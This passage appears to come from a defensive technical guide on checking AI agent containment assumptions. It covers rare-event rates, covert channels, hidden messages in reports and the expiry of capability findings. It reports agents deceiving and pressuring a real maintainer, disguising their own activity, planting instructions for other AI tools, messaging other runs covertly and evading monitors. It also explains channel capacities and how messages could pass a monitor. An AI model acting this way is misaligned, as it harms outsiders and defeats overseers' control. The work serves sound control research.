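The deployment count has to use the same unit as the test. Zhao notes that one demand on a language model might be a single prompt and answer, or a whole billing dispute that takes several turns. For the invented design, the reviewer has to settle four things.

- Runs: each test attempt had at least the full budget of a run, so A1 counts a run as one opportunity.
- Retries: if the system restarts a fifth of its runs once, there are 24,000 opportunities a month instead of 20,000.
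- Steps: an agent might send the mirror 200 requests in a run, or 4 million requests a month across all runs. The reviewer shouldn't apply a rate per run to 4 million requests. If the testers measured a rate *s* per request, the rate per run is 1 − (1 − *s*)^200.
- Services: an agent may be able to attack three other services besides the mirror. If each of the four had an independent success rate of 1 in 10,000, the laboratory should expect about eight successes a month, and the chance of at least one would be 99.97%.

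She should also count any other workload that uses the same mirror. Agents in another team's training runs that share it have the same opportunity to attack it, even if their tasks are unrelated to the design under review.

### The mix of tasks

A1 covers the case in which the model attacks the mirror in every run. In most runs the model will not attack, so a laboratory may want to multiply the success rate by the share of runs in which it tries. That share reflects the model's propensity to attack and can depend heavily on the tasks.

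In an invented example, 19,000 of the month's 20,000 runs have ordinary tasks, and the agent attacks the mirror in 1 of every 10,000 of them. The other 1,000 have blocked tasks, which the agent can't finish by permitted means, and it attacks in half of those. The laboratory would see about 502 attacks, 500 of them from the 5% of runs with blocked tasks. If a new project raised the number of blocked tasks to 3,000 while the total number of runs stayed the same, attacks would roughly triple. A test set without blocked tasks would have shown almost no attacks.

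Software engineers use the term "operational profile" for how often a system is put to each of its uses. Zhao illustrates its effect with GPT-4o, which scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another. A user whose work is nine-tenths like the first test and one-tenth like the second would get correct answers about 87% of the time, while a user with the opposite mix would get them about 59% of the time.

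Real traffic is the obvious source for the mix. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, had a new model write the next reply in conversations between OpenAI's users and an earlier model. They measured how often the new model misbehaved, then compared this with how often it did so after release. Across 60 forecasts, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

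Individual forecasts could still be badly wrong. For example, GPT-5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. Overall, their method did no better than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, though it was usually more accurate where a rate had changed by at least half. The largest errors came mainly from differences between the simulated and real environments.

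Agents make this harder because their next step depends on files and services that the simulation has to imitate. OpenAI had another model imitate the tools, with access to the original code and past responses. A model asked to pick the real run from each pair chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, about what guessing would give. The method is therefore promising for estimating how often agents attack something unprompted, but it can still miss rare events. Williams and colleagues warn that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations probably won't appear in a simulation of 1 million. By the formula above, the chance of seeing it is about 10%.

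### The UK AISI incident of July 2026

A rate from a real incident needs the same scrutiny. Between July 25 and July 28, 2026, agents that UK AISI was testing took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), staff were comparing a new simulated network with an existing one, and ran seven models a total of 122 times inside virtual machines. To measure the models' full ability, they had switched off the developers' cyber filters and given the agents open internet access.

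On the morning of July 28, UK AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through an anonymity network. The evaluation team found that an agent had proposed a malicious change to a public open-source project. UK AISI stopped all runs and isolated the machines within about an hour of the alert.

Its review found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Most belonged to one sustained effort by a Mythos 5 agent, which researched the project's maintainers and created false identities to press one of them into approving its code. When somebody publicly challenged the change, the agent altered its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent malicious files to real people and planted instructions where it thought other AI coding tools might follow them. Scientific American's *AI agents went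 rogue again* reports that UK AISI considered this the clearest case it had seen of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

The maintainer rejected the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but says several cases came close, and that avoiding harm in them depended on people being careful.

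The agents were trying to complete their exercise. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't do so within the permitted scope. But agents behaved the same way in some runs where they had the instructions they needed, so the mistake can't be the whole explanation. UK AISI hadn't told them to leave outside people alone, because earlier models hadn't seemed to need that instruction. It concedes that it was too slow to revisit its decision to allow internet access as models improved, and that it had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. It doesn't yet know how far the agents realised that their targets were real.

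No agent tried to break out of the sandbox or attack UK AISI's own systems. UK AISI now plans to require a justification for internet access in each evaluation, monitor runs in real time and check that every task has a permitted solution.

### Two rates with different denominators

In the UK AISI incident, 10 of 122 runs were affected. Anthropic found 6 affected runs out of 141,006 in the review that followed OpenAI's disclosure. UK AISI's rate is about 1,900 times higher, but the two rates measure different things.

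| | UK AISI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Affected runs | 10 of 122 | 6 of 141,006 |
| Rate | 8.2% | 0.004%, or 1 in 23,500 |
| 95% interval, if runs were independent | 4.5% to 14.4% | 1 in 64,000 to 1 in 10,800 |
| Runs in the denominator | Attempts at two difficult exercises, all with deliberate internet access | Past evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access |
| What made a run count | Unauthorised action on the live internet | Reaching the internet and breaking into a real organisation's systems |

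UK AISI's denominator contains only hard exercises that gave an agent a reason to look for help outside, while Anthropic's is a much larger collection of past evaluations. Anthropic counted a run only if it ended in a break-in, whereas UK AISI also counted unsuccessful attempts.

An average over models can also mislead. In UK AISI's test, 9 of the 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%) were affected, compared with 1 of the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs (3%) and none of the 44 runs of the other five models. A laboratory planning to use Mythos 5 would be wrong to rely on the 8.2% average across all seven models.

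The agents in both cases had an open route to the internet and no barrier to defeat, so neither rate measures sandbox escape per attempt. If the invented laboratory applied these rates to its 20,000 runs, it would expect about 1,640 incidents a month from UK AISI's rate and fewer than one from Anthropic's. The reviewer shouldn't use either rate for A1 or A2.

### When one run's discovery reaches the others

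The intervals in the table are too narrow because the affected runs weren't independent. One of UK AISI's agents left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge. It also left accounts and material that later agents found and used. Four of Anthropic's six runs attacked the same company.

Attempts in a test can also be correlated. Zhao warns that 2,000 related observations may contain far less information than 2,000 independent ones. A rule of thumb from survey statistics is to divide the number of attempts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the size of each group of related attempts and *r* is the correlation within a group. Suppose the laboratory's 250 clean attempts came from 25 starting set-ups, each repeated ten times, with a correlation of 0.5. They would then be equivalent to about 45 independent attempts, which would raise the upper bound on the success rate from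 1.2% to 6.4%.

In deployment, communication between runs can turn one success into many. Suppose each run in the invented example has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way through the mirror. The first agent to find one leaves a note, and 5% of later runs read it and get through too. The chance of at least one success in the month is still 86%, because the note exists only after the first success. But on average about 11,350 runs would follow that success, and 5% of them would get through using the note, so the laboratory should expect about 570 successes instead of two. If each day it wiped everything that agents could leave for each other, the number would fall to about 35.

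Sharing can also make a first success more likely. Suppose an attack requires three separate discoveries, and a run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making each one. A run working alone has a 1 in a trillion chance of making all three, so the chance that any run succeeds in a month is about 1 in 50 million. If every run can read what earlier runs discovered, the group needs to make each discovery only once. It then has an 86% chance of making any given discovery within the month, and a 65% chance of making all three. Testing agents one at a time would not reveal this increase in risk.

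Runs may depend on each other even without communicating, because they all use the same mirror. Suppose each release has a 1% chance of containing a usable flaw, and 1% of runs would exploit such a flaw if it were there. The average success rate is still 1 in 10,000 and the expected number of successes is still two, but in 99 months out of 100 no run would succeed, and in the other month about 200 would. This case is easier to test for, since 300 attempts on a flawed release would have a 95% chance of revealing the flaw. However, the laboratory would have to test every new release, because a clean result for one is little evidence about the next.

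### Success within k tries

AI researchers often report "pass@k", the chance that a model solves a task at least once in *k* tries. For a single task with independent tries, it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, the same formula as before. The risk across the hypothetical month is in effect pass@20,000.

To estimate pass@k from *n* trials with *c* successes, testers usually calculate the share of all possible groups of *k* trials that contain at least one success. This is 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With 2 successes in 10 trials, pass@5 is 78%. The method can't estimate pass@k when *k* is larger than *n*. If no trial succeeded, the estimate is zero for every *k*, and the reviewer needs the upper bound instead.

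An average over several tasks can't replace a success rate for the task she cares about. A first-try score of 10% may mean that a model has a 10% chance on every task, in which case 20 tries at each would solve 88% of them. Or the model may always solve one task in ten and never solve the rest, in which case extra tries add nothing. Repeated trials on the copy of the mirror would show which is closer to the truth.

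*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows that testing a model once per request can greatly understate how many requests it will answer harmfully over repeated attempts. The study put 313 harmful requests to five small safety-trained models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, choosing its most likely words. Over 10,000 sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Qwen2.5-7B also started at 1.6% but reached only 63.9%, so two models with the same rate on a single attempt can differ over many.

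### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

Since nobody can run a million attempts on every design, several groups have tried to estimate rare events from fewer. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from the riskiest queries in a small test. They give each query an "elicitation probability", the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Their method works like this:

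1. Draw a sample of queries, say 1,000, from the same source as the queries in deployment.
2. Estimate each query's elicitation probability *p*, either by sampling many answers or by calculating how likely the model is to produce a particular harmful one.
3. Convert each *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), and take the ten highest.
4. Fit a straight line between these scores and the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher.
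5. Extend the line to estimate the highest probabilities in a much larger set of queries.

They can also use the extended distribution to calculate the chance of at least one bad answer, which is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ). This is the earlier formula with a different rate for each query.

The straight line implies that every tenfold increase in queries shrinks −log *p* by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a 1 in 10^8 probability of failure and the riskiest of 1,000 has 1 in 10^6, so the test almost certainly shows no failures. The exponent has fallen by a quarter, from 8 to 6. If it falls by a quarter with each further tenfold increase, the riskiest of 10,000 queries will have a probability of about 1 in 32,000, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1 in 2,400.

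Jones and colleagues tested this method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 queries for each. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the predictions were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all their forecasts of the riskiest query, 72% were that accurate. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some errors must have been very large. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

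This forecasting method is useful for deciding where to investigate further but isn't accurate enough to certify a containment design. The deployments in these experiments were at most 1,000 times larger than the tests, and both drew their queries from the same source. Most of the results concern the probability of one specific harmful sentence. Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller, more realistic trial with sampled answers, where they correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the riskiest query would succeed more than half the time.

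The method also cannot extrapolate if the model fails in all 250 attacks on the mirror, because every estimated probability is then zero and there is no line to fit. Even a good fit could give wrong predictions if conditions change. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Hilton thinks studying a model's internal workings is more promising than sampling its behaviour, though his team's experiments used very small models with one to four layers.

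Another approach makes the rare event common, then corrects the estimate. Angell and colleagues sampled answers from an altered, less safe version of each model, and weighted each answer by the original model's probability of giving it divided by the altered version's. If the altered version gives a certain harmful answer 1 time in 10 and the original 1 time in 10,000, each occurrence counts as a thousandth. This let them estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) applies the same correction to questions, after identifying which kinds a model tends to get wrong.

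The invented laboratory might sample from the version it trained on successful attacks, but the correction multiplies a ratio for every token the model writes. Angell and colleagues tested single answers from models that don't reason before replying. Over a run of up to 10 million tokens, the resulting weights would probably vary too much to give a usable estimate.

A more practical option is to divide the rare event into stages that are each fairly common. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used a version of this method to estimate how often prompts cause extremely long or repetitive answers, with as few as 200 evaluations. They set a series of rising thresholds, estimated the chance of passing each one given that the previous one had been passed, and multiplied the results. Their prompts came from an artificial distribution,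 so they warn against treating the results as rates in deployment.

For A1, the stages might be finding a weakness in the mirror, triggering it, and gaining control. If the agent finds a weakness in 1 run in 10, triggers it in 1 in 20 of those, and gains control in 1 in 50 of those, the overall rate is 1 in 10,000. The laboratory could measure the later stages by starting new runs from the point earlier ones had reached, which would take hundreds of runs instead of tens of thousands. The estimate would cover only attacks that go through those three stages, so it would leave out an agent that stores a file on the mirror with permissions it already has.

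## Checking assumptions about hidden messages and contact between runs

In the invented design, an agent that gets through the mirror and leaves a note for other runs could raise the expected number of successes from two a month to about 570. A3, the assumption that runs cannot contact each other, therefore affects every estimate of risk. A4, the assumption that reports carry no hidden messages, concerns the one output that the laboratory deliberately passes on. For both assumptions, a reviewer can measure how much information a route could carry, rather than how skilled the model is. This method, covert-channel analysis, grew out of Lampson's 1973 note on confinement.

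### Listing what can change and who can see it

*Shared Resource Matrix Methodology* (Kemmerer, 1983) describes a way to find such channels that UC Davis (2026) still teaches. The analyst draws a table with a row for every attribute of every shared resource, such as a file's contents or whether the file is locked, and a column for every operation a program can carry out. In each cell, she marks whether the operation reads or changes the attribute. If one program can change an attribute and another can read it, the two may have a channel, even if nobody thinks of that attribute as a place to keep data.

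Kemmerer sets four conditions for a storage channel. Both programs must have access to the same attribute, the sender must be able to change it, the receiver must be able to detect the change, and both need a way to start the exchange and stay synchronized. A timing channel also needs a clock that both can read, and the sender must be able to affect how long an operation takes for the receiver.

The access, change and detection conditions are facts about the system, so an engineer can check them. Only starting the exchange and keeping it synchronized depend on how capable the sender and receiver are. If the laboratory can prevent any one of the first three conditions from being met, the reviewer doesn't need to know what the model can do.

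The table also has to include indirect effects. Suppose the invented laboratory has a program that reads the mirror's logs every night and deletes packages nobody has used. Runs can't read the logs, but they can see which packages were deleted, so they can learn something about what earlier runs did.

### Estimating capacity

Once the analyst has found a channel, she estimates its capacity, the highest rate at which it could carry information without errors. In *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, Gligor (1993) explained to makers of computers that had to meet the US Defense Department's security criteria how to do this. In the simpler of his two methods, the analyst adds up the time it takes to set one bit, read it and switch between the two programs. For one channel in the Secure Xenix operating system, setting took about 3 milliseconds on average, reading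 12 and switching 6, so each bit took about 21 milliseconds and the channel could carry about 47 bits per second. Another channel in the same system relied on a much slower operation and could carry only about half a bit per second.

These figures don't account for interference from other programs, which can cut the rate by up to about 75%, or for the time the sender and receiver spend synchronizing. Gligor leaves both out because he wants the maximum rate.

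He describes three ways to handle a channel. Designers can remove it, often by no longer sharing the resource. They can narrow it with delays or random noise. Or they can record its use, which deters people who don't want to get caught. But innocent activity can look the same as covert use, and a sender can encrypt the message so that nobody can tell from the records what leaked.

The Defense Department's guidelines recommended removing channels of more than 0.1 bits per second where possible, cutting any that remained to 1 bit per second or less, and ignoring those below 0.1. Gligor thought these limits poorly justified, because the harm depends on what leaks. At 0.1 bits per second, a 64-bit encryption key would leak in under 11 minutes. For a key that stays in use for eight hours, he suggested a limit of 0.002 bits per second. Yet a channel of 10,000 bits per second might be tolerable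 on a system that holds 10,000 satellite images, since it would leak less than 0.2% of them in an hour.

### What the invented runs share

For A3, the reviewer starts with four things that the runs have in common.

| Shared resource | How one run could change it | How another run could observe it | What the laboratory can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror cache | By fetching a package the mirror didn't yet hold | By checking what the mirror holds or how fast it responds | Give each run its own fixed copy of the packages |
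| Read credential | By using up any request allowance attached to it | By reaching the limit early | Issue one credential per run, with separate allowances |
| Logs | By making requests, which add entries | Only if runs can read the logs or see something that depends on them | Keep logs, and decisions based on them, out of the runs' reach |
| Timing | By keeping the mirror or a shared processor busy | By measuring delays | Separate the hardware, or make delays uninformative |

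The cache matters because it can show an agent that others are running, which gives it a reason to try to contact them. According to Wijk and colleagues, agents at OpenAI noticed that others were running in parallel because they could see what the others had fetched from the package server.

If the laboratory puts a read-only copy of the approved packages on each virtual machine, one run cannot change what another finds there. An engineer can confirm this by making changes in one run and looking for them in a second. A capability test of this route would then be pointless, because even a model that could hide messages perfectly would have nowhere to write them. The drawbacks are that agents could use only packages approved in advance, and the laboratory would have to rebuild the copy for each update.

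Removing only part of what the runs share may not be enough. OpenAI reports that after it withdrew the shared credential in July 2026, agents left messages in a part of the package server that was not meant for storing them. The credential had made leaving messages easier, but the agents needed only the server.

Timing is the hardest of the four to remove. Gligor's guide suggests letting programs share hardware at the same time only if they have the same security level. No two runs in the invented design may communicate, so each would need its own machine. A cheaper option is to blur the clocks that programs can see, which slowed one computer in the guide by 5–6%.

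Suppose the laboratory accepts a timing channel that carries one bit every ten seconds. That rate, 0.1 bits per second, is at the bottom of the Defense Department's range. But a run lasts up to 24 hours, and in that time the channel could carry 8,640 bits, or about a kilobyte, which is enough for a credential or a short description of a flaw. For agents that work all day, the reviewer should therefore limit the total number of bits per run as well as the rate.

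She also shouldn't rely on the mirror's manual to fill in the table. Gligor compared a table based on a system's manuals with an automated analysis of its source code, and found that the manuals had missed about half the relevant operations for one shared variable and a third for another. But source-code analysis can be slow and raise false alarms. One method took two programmer-years on Secure Xenix, and in a study of a different system, only 14 of 68 suspicious information flows caused covert channels. These difficulties are another reason to stop sharing a complicated server instead of trying to list everything it might reveal.

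### How much a report could carry

The laboratory can't deal with A4 by removing the channel, because the channel is the report, but it can estimate the channel's capacity. If the monitoring model would pass *M* different versions of a report, and a receiver could tell them all apart, the report can carry log₂ *M* bits. Each free choice between two equally natural words doubles *M* and so adds one bit.

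If the agent can freely choose 0.1 bits per token, or one bit in every ten tokens, a 2,000-token report could carry 200 bits. The month's 20,000 reports could then carry 4 million bits, or 500 kilobytes.

| Freely choosable bits per token | One report | 20,000 reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 20 bits | 50 kilobytes |
| 0.1 | 200 bits | 500 kilobytes |
| 1 | 2,000 bits | 5 megabytes |
| 16.6 (any token from a vocabulary of 100,000) | about 33,200 bits | 83 megabytes |

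The 0.1 figure is invented, and the answer depends heavily on it. Only the bottom row holds no matter how poor the monitor is, because it allows for any sequence of tokens, including gibberish. The other rows assume that the monitor rejects reports that read strangely and that the agent can't change the substance of its reports unnoticed.

Whether 200 bits matters depends on what the agent might send. Three 64-bit keys would fit in one report, but smuggling out a one-terabyte model at 500 kilobytes a month would take about 167,000 years. The reviewer should therefore find out which short secrets a run can reach, such as the read credential in the invented design.

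All these figures are upper limits, because a hidden message has no effect without a receiver that knows the code. The laboratory can trace which people and models receive the reports. An outsider might read published reports, a later run might get earlier reports as background material, or the laboratory might train its next model on them. If only a few employees read the reports and nobody gives them to another model, a hidden message has few possible receivers.

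Relying on the lack of an agreed code is less safe. Two runs of the same model have the same training and often similar instructions, so they might settle on the same code without any contact. They would probably make mistakes, which would lower the usable capacity. To send one long message across many reports, they would also have to divide it up, which is difficult if A3 holds. But a single report can carry a short message without that cooperation.

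### Testing for hidden messages

OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra bear on A4 indirectly, because they concern the model's chain of thought and not its finished reports. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's September 2026 warning that Astra shows "a substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with earlier models, meaning it is harder to tell what the model is doing by reading its reasoning.

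OpenAI concluded that models of Astra's class could evade its chain-of-thought monitors under adversarial conditions. The evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade the monitors. Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. OpenAI had seen no evidence of steganographic reasoning, in which a model hides its reasoning inside ordinary, seemingly unrelated text, so it suggests that the risk of evasion may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning.

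This does little to support A4. Passing on a credential may not take much reasoning, and not observing steganography doesn't show that the model is incapable of it. Forkast, a news site, reports that a measure of how far the model can control its own chain of thought rose from 16.1% for Sol to 60.9% for Astra, which it treats as an improvement. A model with more control over its reasoning text may also have more control over the wording of its reports, though the score doesn't measure that.

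Evading a monitor and sending a hidden message are also different skills, because a model can evade a monitor just by leaving something out, while a hidden message must contain something that a receiver can recover. A test of A4 therefore needs a sender, the monitor that the design will use, and a receiver.

The invented laboratory could give one run a random 20-bit number and ask it to write an ordinary report from which a second run can recover the number. The chance of guessing the number is about 1 in a million, so even one success would be convincing. The laboratory should run some trials in which the two runs have agreed on a code and others in which they haven't, to see how much protection the lack of an agreed code gives. It could then use longer numbers to find out how much information the model can hide in a report.

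Testers also need to record how often the monitor flags honest reports. If it flags 1%, staff will have 200 false alarms to read each month, and they may stop reading them carefully. If the laboratory then makes the monitor more lenient, it has to repeat the test.

A successful transmission gives a lower bound on how much the model can hide. A failed one is as hard to interpret as any other failed capability test, because the model may, for example, have refused or sandbagged. It therefore can't replace the upper bound calculated from the report's length and format.

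### Why one agent can't stand in for many

A test with a single agent can't reveal contact between runs or show how an agent responds to other agents' messages, because there are no other agents. According to Wijk and colleagues, 533 agents were on the message board after the attack on Hugging Face took off, and over 90% of them quickly joined in.

A group can also learn things that no single run can. Some of OpenAI's agents arranged for information about the scoring process to reach the board after their own runs had ended. An agent working alone might trigger the same process, but its run would end before it could learn the result. Work also spread well beyond the agents that planned it. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received assignments that traced back to one coordinator.

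Developers may have taught their models some of the skills that A3 assumes they lack. OpenAI says its agents are meant to stay isolated from each other in most training and evaluation, but it sometimes lets them delegate work to other agents and communicate with them. In its technical report, OpenAI says it believes that improvised communication generalised from this training. Some agents first wrote notes in shared systems as a memory aid or to test the system. Others found the notes and inferred that other agents were present, so contact could begin without the first agent intending it.

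OpenAI measured this behaviour by reviewing training and evaluation records. It now plans more evaluations of interactions between agents, to make the agents more resistant to messages from unverified sources. These evaluations could show whether an agent ignores an invitation to cooperate. Checking A3 also requires a test of whether agents can make contact when they try.

### What a multi-run test needs

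The invented laboratory would have to leave shared state in place between runs. Many tests start each run from a clean environment, which makes results easier to compare but erases anything one run leaves for the next. Its test should also last long enough for messages to build up. At OpenAI, 22 days passed between the first file an agent is known to have written to the package server and the first note asking other agents for help.

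The number of runs matters because the first message may be rare. If 1 run in 10,000 leaves a message, a test of 200 runs has only a 2% chance of including such a run, even though one is likely within a month of deployment. The laboratory can partly solve this problem by planting a message itself. If 5% of runs would respond to it, 200 runs should produce about ten responses. The laboratory could then estimate separately how often a first message appears and how quickly other runs respond to it.

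The tasks should reward contact between runs. For example, testers can give each run part of a random file and ask it to submit the whole file. No run can guess the missing parts, so one that submits them must have received them from somewhere. To measure capability, the testers should tell the agents that they may use any route to reach each other. To measure propensity, they should leave out that permission and include some tasks that look impossible to finish alone. Testers can then find out which shared resources the agents were using by repeating the test with one removed at a time.

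Wiping a server before a test removes the messages on it, but a model may already have learned to look for them. The agents that built the second message board at OpenAI had trained while the first was available. The laboratory should test the version of the model that it will deploy, after all training is complete.

### Capacity limits and what they cost

A finding that a model failed to send hidden messages applies only to that model under the test's conditions. But if a report must be one of 16 fixed messages, its contents can carry at most 4 bits, however capable the model is. The reviewer therefore doesn't need to worry about elicitation or sandbagging when she relies on this limit, but she needs to recalculate it if someone adds a comment box to the report.

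For the invented design, the options might look like this.

| Report format | Most that one report could carry | Most in a month | What the laboratory loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens of free text | 200 bits, if the assumed 0.1 bits per token is right | 500 kilobytes | Nothing |
| 200 tokens of free text | 20 bits, on the same assumption | 50 kilobytes | Most of the detail |
| 20 questions with four possible answers each | 40 bits | 100 kilobytes | Explanations and unexpected findings |
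| One yes-or-no answer | 1 bit | 2.5 kilobytes | Nearly everything except the result |

Only the questionnaire's figure is a real limit. The 200-token report's lower figure depends on the assumption about free choice, without which 200 tokens could carry about 3,300 bits. The laboratory should also release all reports at fixed times, because a run that could choose among 1,000 distinguishable moments to finish would add about 10 bits to any of these formats.

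The laboratory could also have a second model rewrite each report in its own words. This would disturb messages that depend on exact wording while keeping most of the report's usefulness. It might not affect messages that depend on which facts the agent included or their order. It would also replace one capability assumption with another, because the laboratory would be relying on the second model's skill.

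Capacity limits apply only to channels that somebody has found. Kemmerer says his method increases confidence that an analyst has found every channel but can't guarantee it. A limit can also be too high to prevent a particular danger, because one bit is enough if a later run is waiting for a signal to do something harmful.

For A3, a limit mainly requires more hardware and makes the work less convenient, though removing a shared cache may have little effect on either. For A4, a limit makes every report less useful. A run that searches for bugs could report "yes" or "no" for each file, but an engineer who has to fix a bug needs to know where it is and why it matters. The laboratory could use fixed answers for routine runs and keep free text for runs that need it, provided that people read the free text and no other agent does.

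## How long a capability finding stays valid

A capacity limit, such as a fixed list of permitted reports, holds for any model until someone changes the format. A finding that depends on a model's failure goes out of date sooner. The invented laboratory tested one model, with one set of tools and one budget, against one release of the mirror. A change to any of these can invalidate the finding.

### What makes a finding expire

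A finding can go out of date when a new model is released, or when a new version of the same model appears under the same name. Developers save many versions of a model, called checkpoints, as they train it. In UK AISI's tests, a later checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated network that an earlier one had failed to complete. The register should therefore identify the exact checkpoint. If the laboratory goes back to an older model, it needs a finding for that one too, because the older model may be better at some tasks. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the test set.

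A change in tools or budget can matter as much as a new model. UK AISI estimates a time horizon for cyber tasks, as METR does for software tasks, but at an 80% success rate instead of 50%. For the strongest models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased this time horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. About 8% of the tasks in UK AISI's set of short cyber exercises were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. As tokens get cheaper, laboratories will tend to allow longer runs, and somebody may raise a limit without thinking of it as a security decision.

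The environment can also change while the model stays the same. An update may add a flaw to the mirror, or a researcher may publish an existing flaw, so the agent no longer has to find it before using it. After UK AISI's tests of December 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to deal with vulnerabilities "within hours, not days", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

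### The margin calculation

Suppose a capability doubles every *d* months, and the best current model is a factor *m* below the level that matters. After *t* months, the best model will be 2^(*t*/*d*) times as capable as today's. It reaches the level that matters when 2^(*t*/*d*) = *m*, so the margin lasts

*t* = *d* × log₂(*m*)

If the model can do 2-hour tasks and the dangerous act is an 8-hour task, *m* is 4 and the margin lasts for two doublings. In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that cyber time horizons were doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months, using results since late 2024. It also used METR's data to calculate a doubling time of 4.2 months for general software tasks.

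| Doubling time | Margin if *m* = 2 | Margin if *m* = 4 | Margin if *m* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months (November 2025) | 8 months | 16 months | 26.6 months |
| 4.7 months (February 2026) | 4.7 months | 9.4 months | 15.6 months |
| 4.2 months (software tasks) | 4.2 months | 8.4 months | 14.0 months |
| 2.9 months (illustration, explained below) | 2.9 months | 5.9 months | 9.8 months |

A reviewer who found a fourfold margin in November 2025 would have expected it to last until March 2027. The new estimate three months later would have moved that date to about September 2026. In May 2026, UK AISI announced that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded both trends, but it couldn't tell whether these results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

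UK AISI later found that the trend for models released over the past year was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens per task than at 2.5 million. It didn't convert this into a doubling time. If the doubling time at the smaller budget were still 4.7 months, a 60% steeper trend would shorten it to 2.9 months, the illustrative figure in the table. The true figure could be shorter, because the newest models were already ahead of the 4.7-month trend.

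The budget affects *m* as well as *d*. In the example with an 8-hour threshold, the model has a fourfold margin at 2.5 million tokens, where its horizon is 2 hours. At 50 million tokens its horizon is 14 hours, which already exceeds the threshold. The reviewer should calculate *m* at the largest budget that any run, or any group of cooperating runs, can use.

The formula describes how the best available model improves over time, but a particular checkpoint doesn't improve by itself, so the calculation is too pessimistic for a laboratory that keeps the same model, tools and software. It is more useful for planning, because it roughly estimates when the laboratory will need a barrier that doesn't depend on the model being weak.

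### Where the calculation fails

Capability sometimes jumps from one model to the next. UK AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. In December, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. The Romanian news site cursdeguvernare.ro, in *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, reports 12 successes in 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 in 11 for GPT-6 Astra. It adds that progress in 2026 exceeded UK AISI's forecasts even though the institute repeatedly raised them.

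A reviewer with only Sol's results would have seen a score of zero and could not have calculated how far Sol was from success. OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra and UK AISI's report that Astra had solved the network were less than three months apart.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several caveats to the result. UK AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection but no human defenders, one important Windows security feature was off, and a router mistake gave the models a better starting position than UK AISI intended. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, which would fit within a run of the invented design, but it used 73.1 million tokens, about seven times the design's limit. If the laboratory raised that limit, it would lose one of the few differences in its favour.

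A smooth trend stops being useful once models can complete the hardest test tasks. UK AISI had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so UK AISI couldn't use them to find the limit of its ability. UK AISI also found that its February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when it left out any single earlier model. The estimate therefore didn't depend on one model, but the next two models still departed from the forecast.

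Some abilities aren't measured on a scale, so they can't double. For example, an agent either can or can't use the credential it already has to leave a file on the mirror. OpenAI defines the Critical level of cyber capability in words, for instance as the ability to develop working zero-day exploits in many hardened critical systems without human help. In August 2026, OpenAI could report only that it couldn't rule out this level for Astra, and a reviewer can't calculate *m* from that finding.

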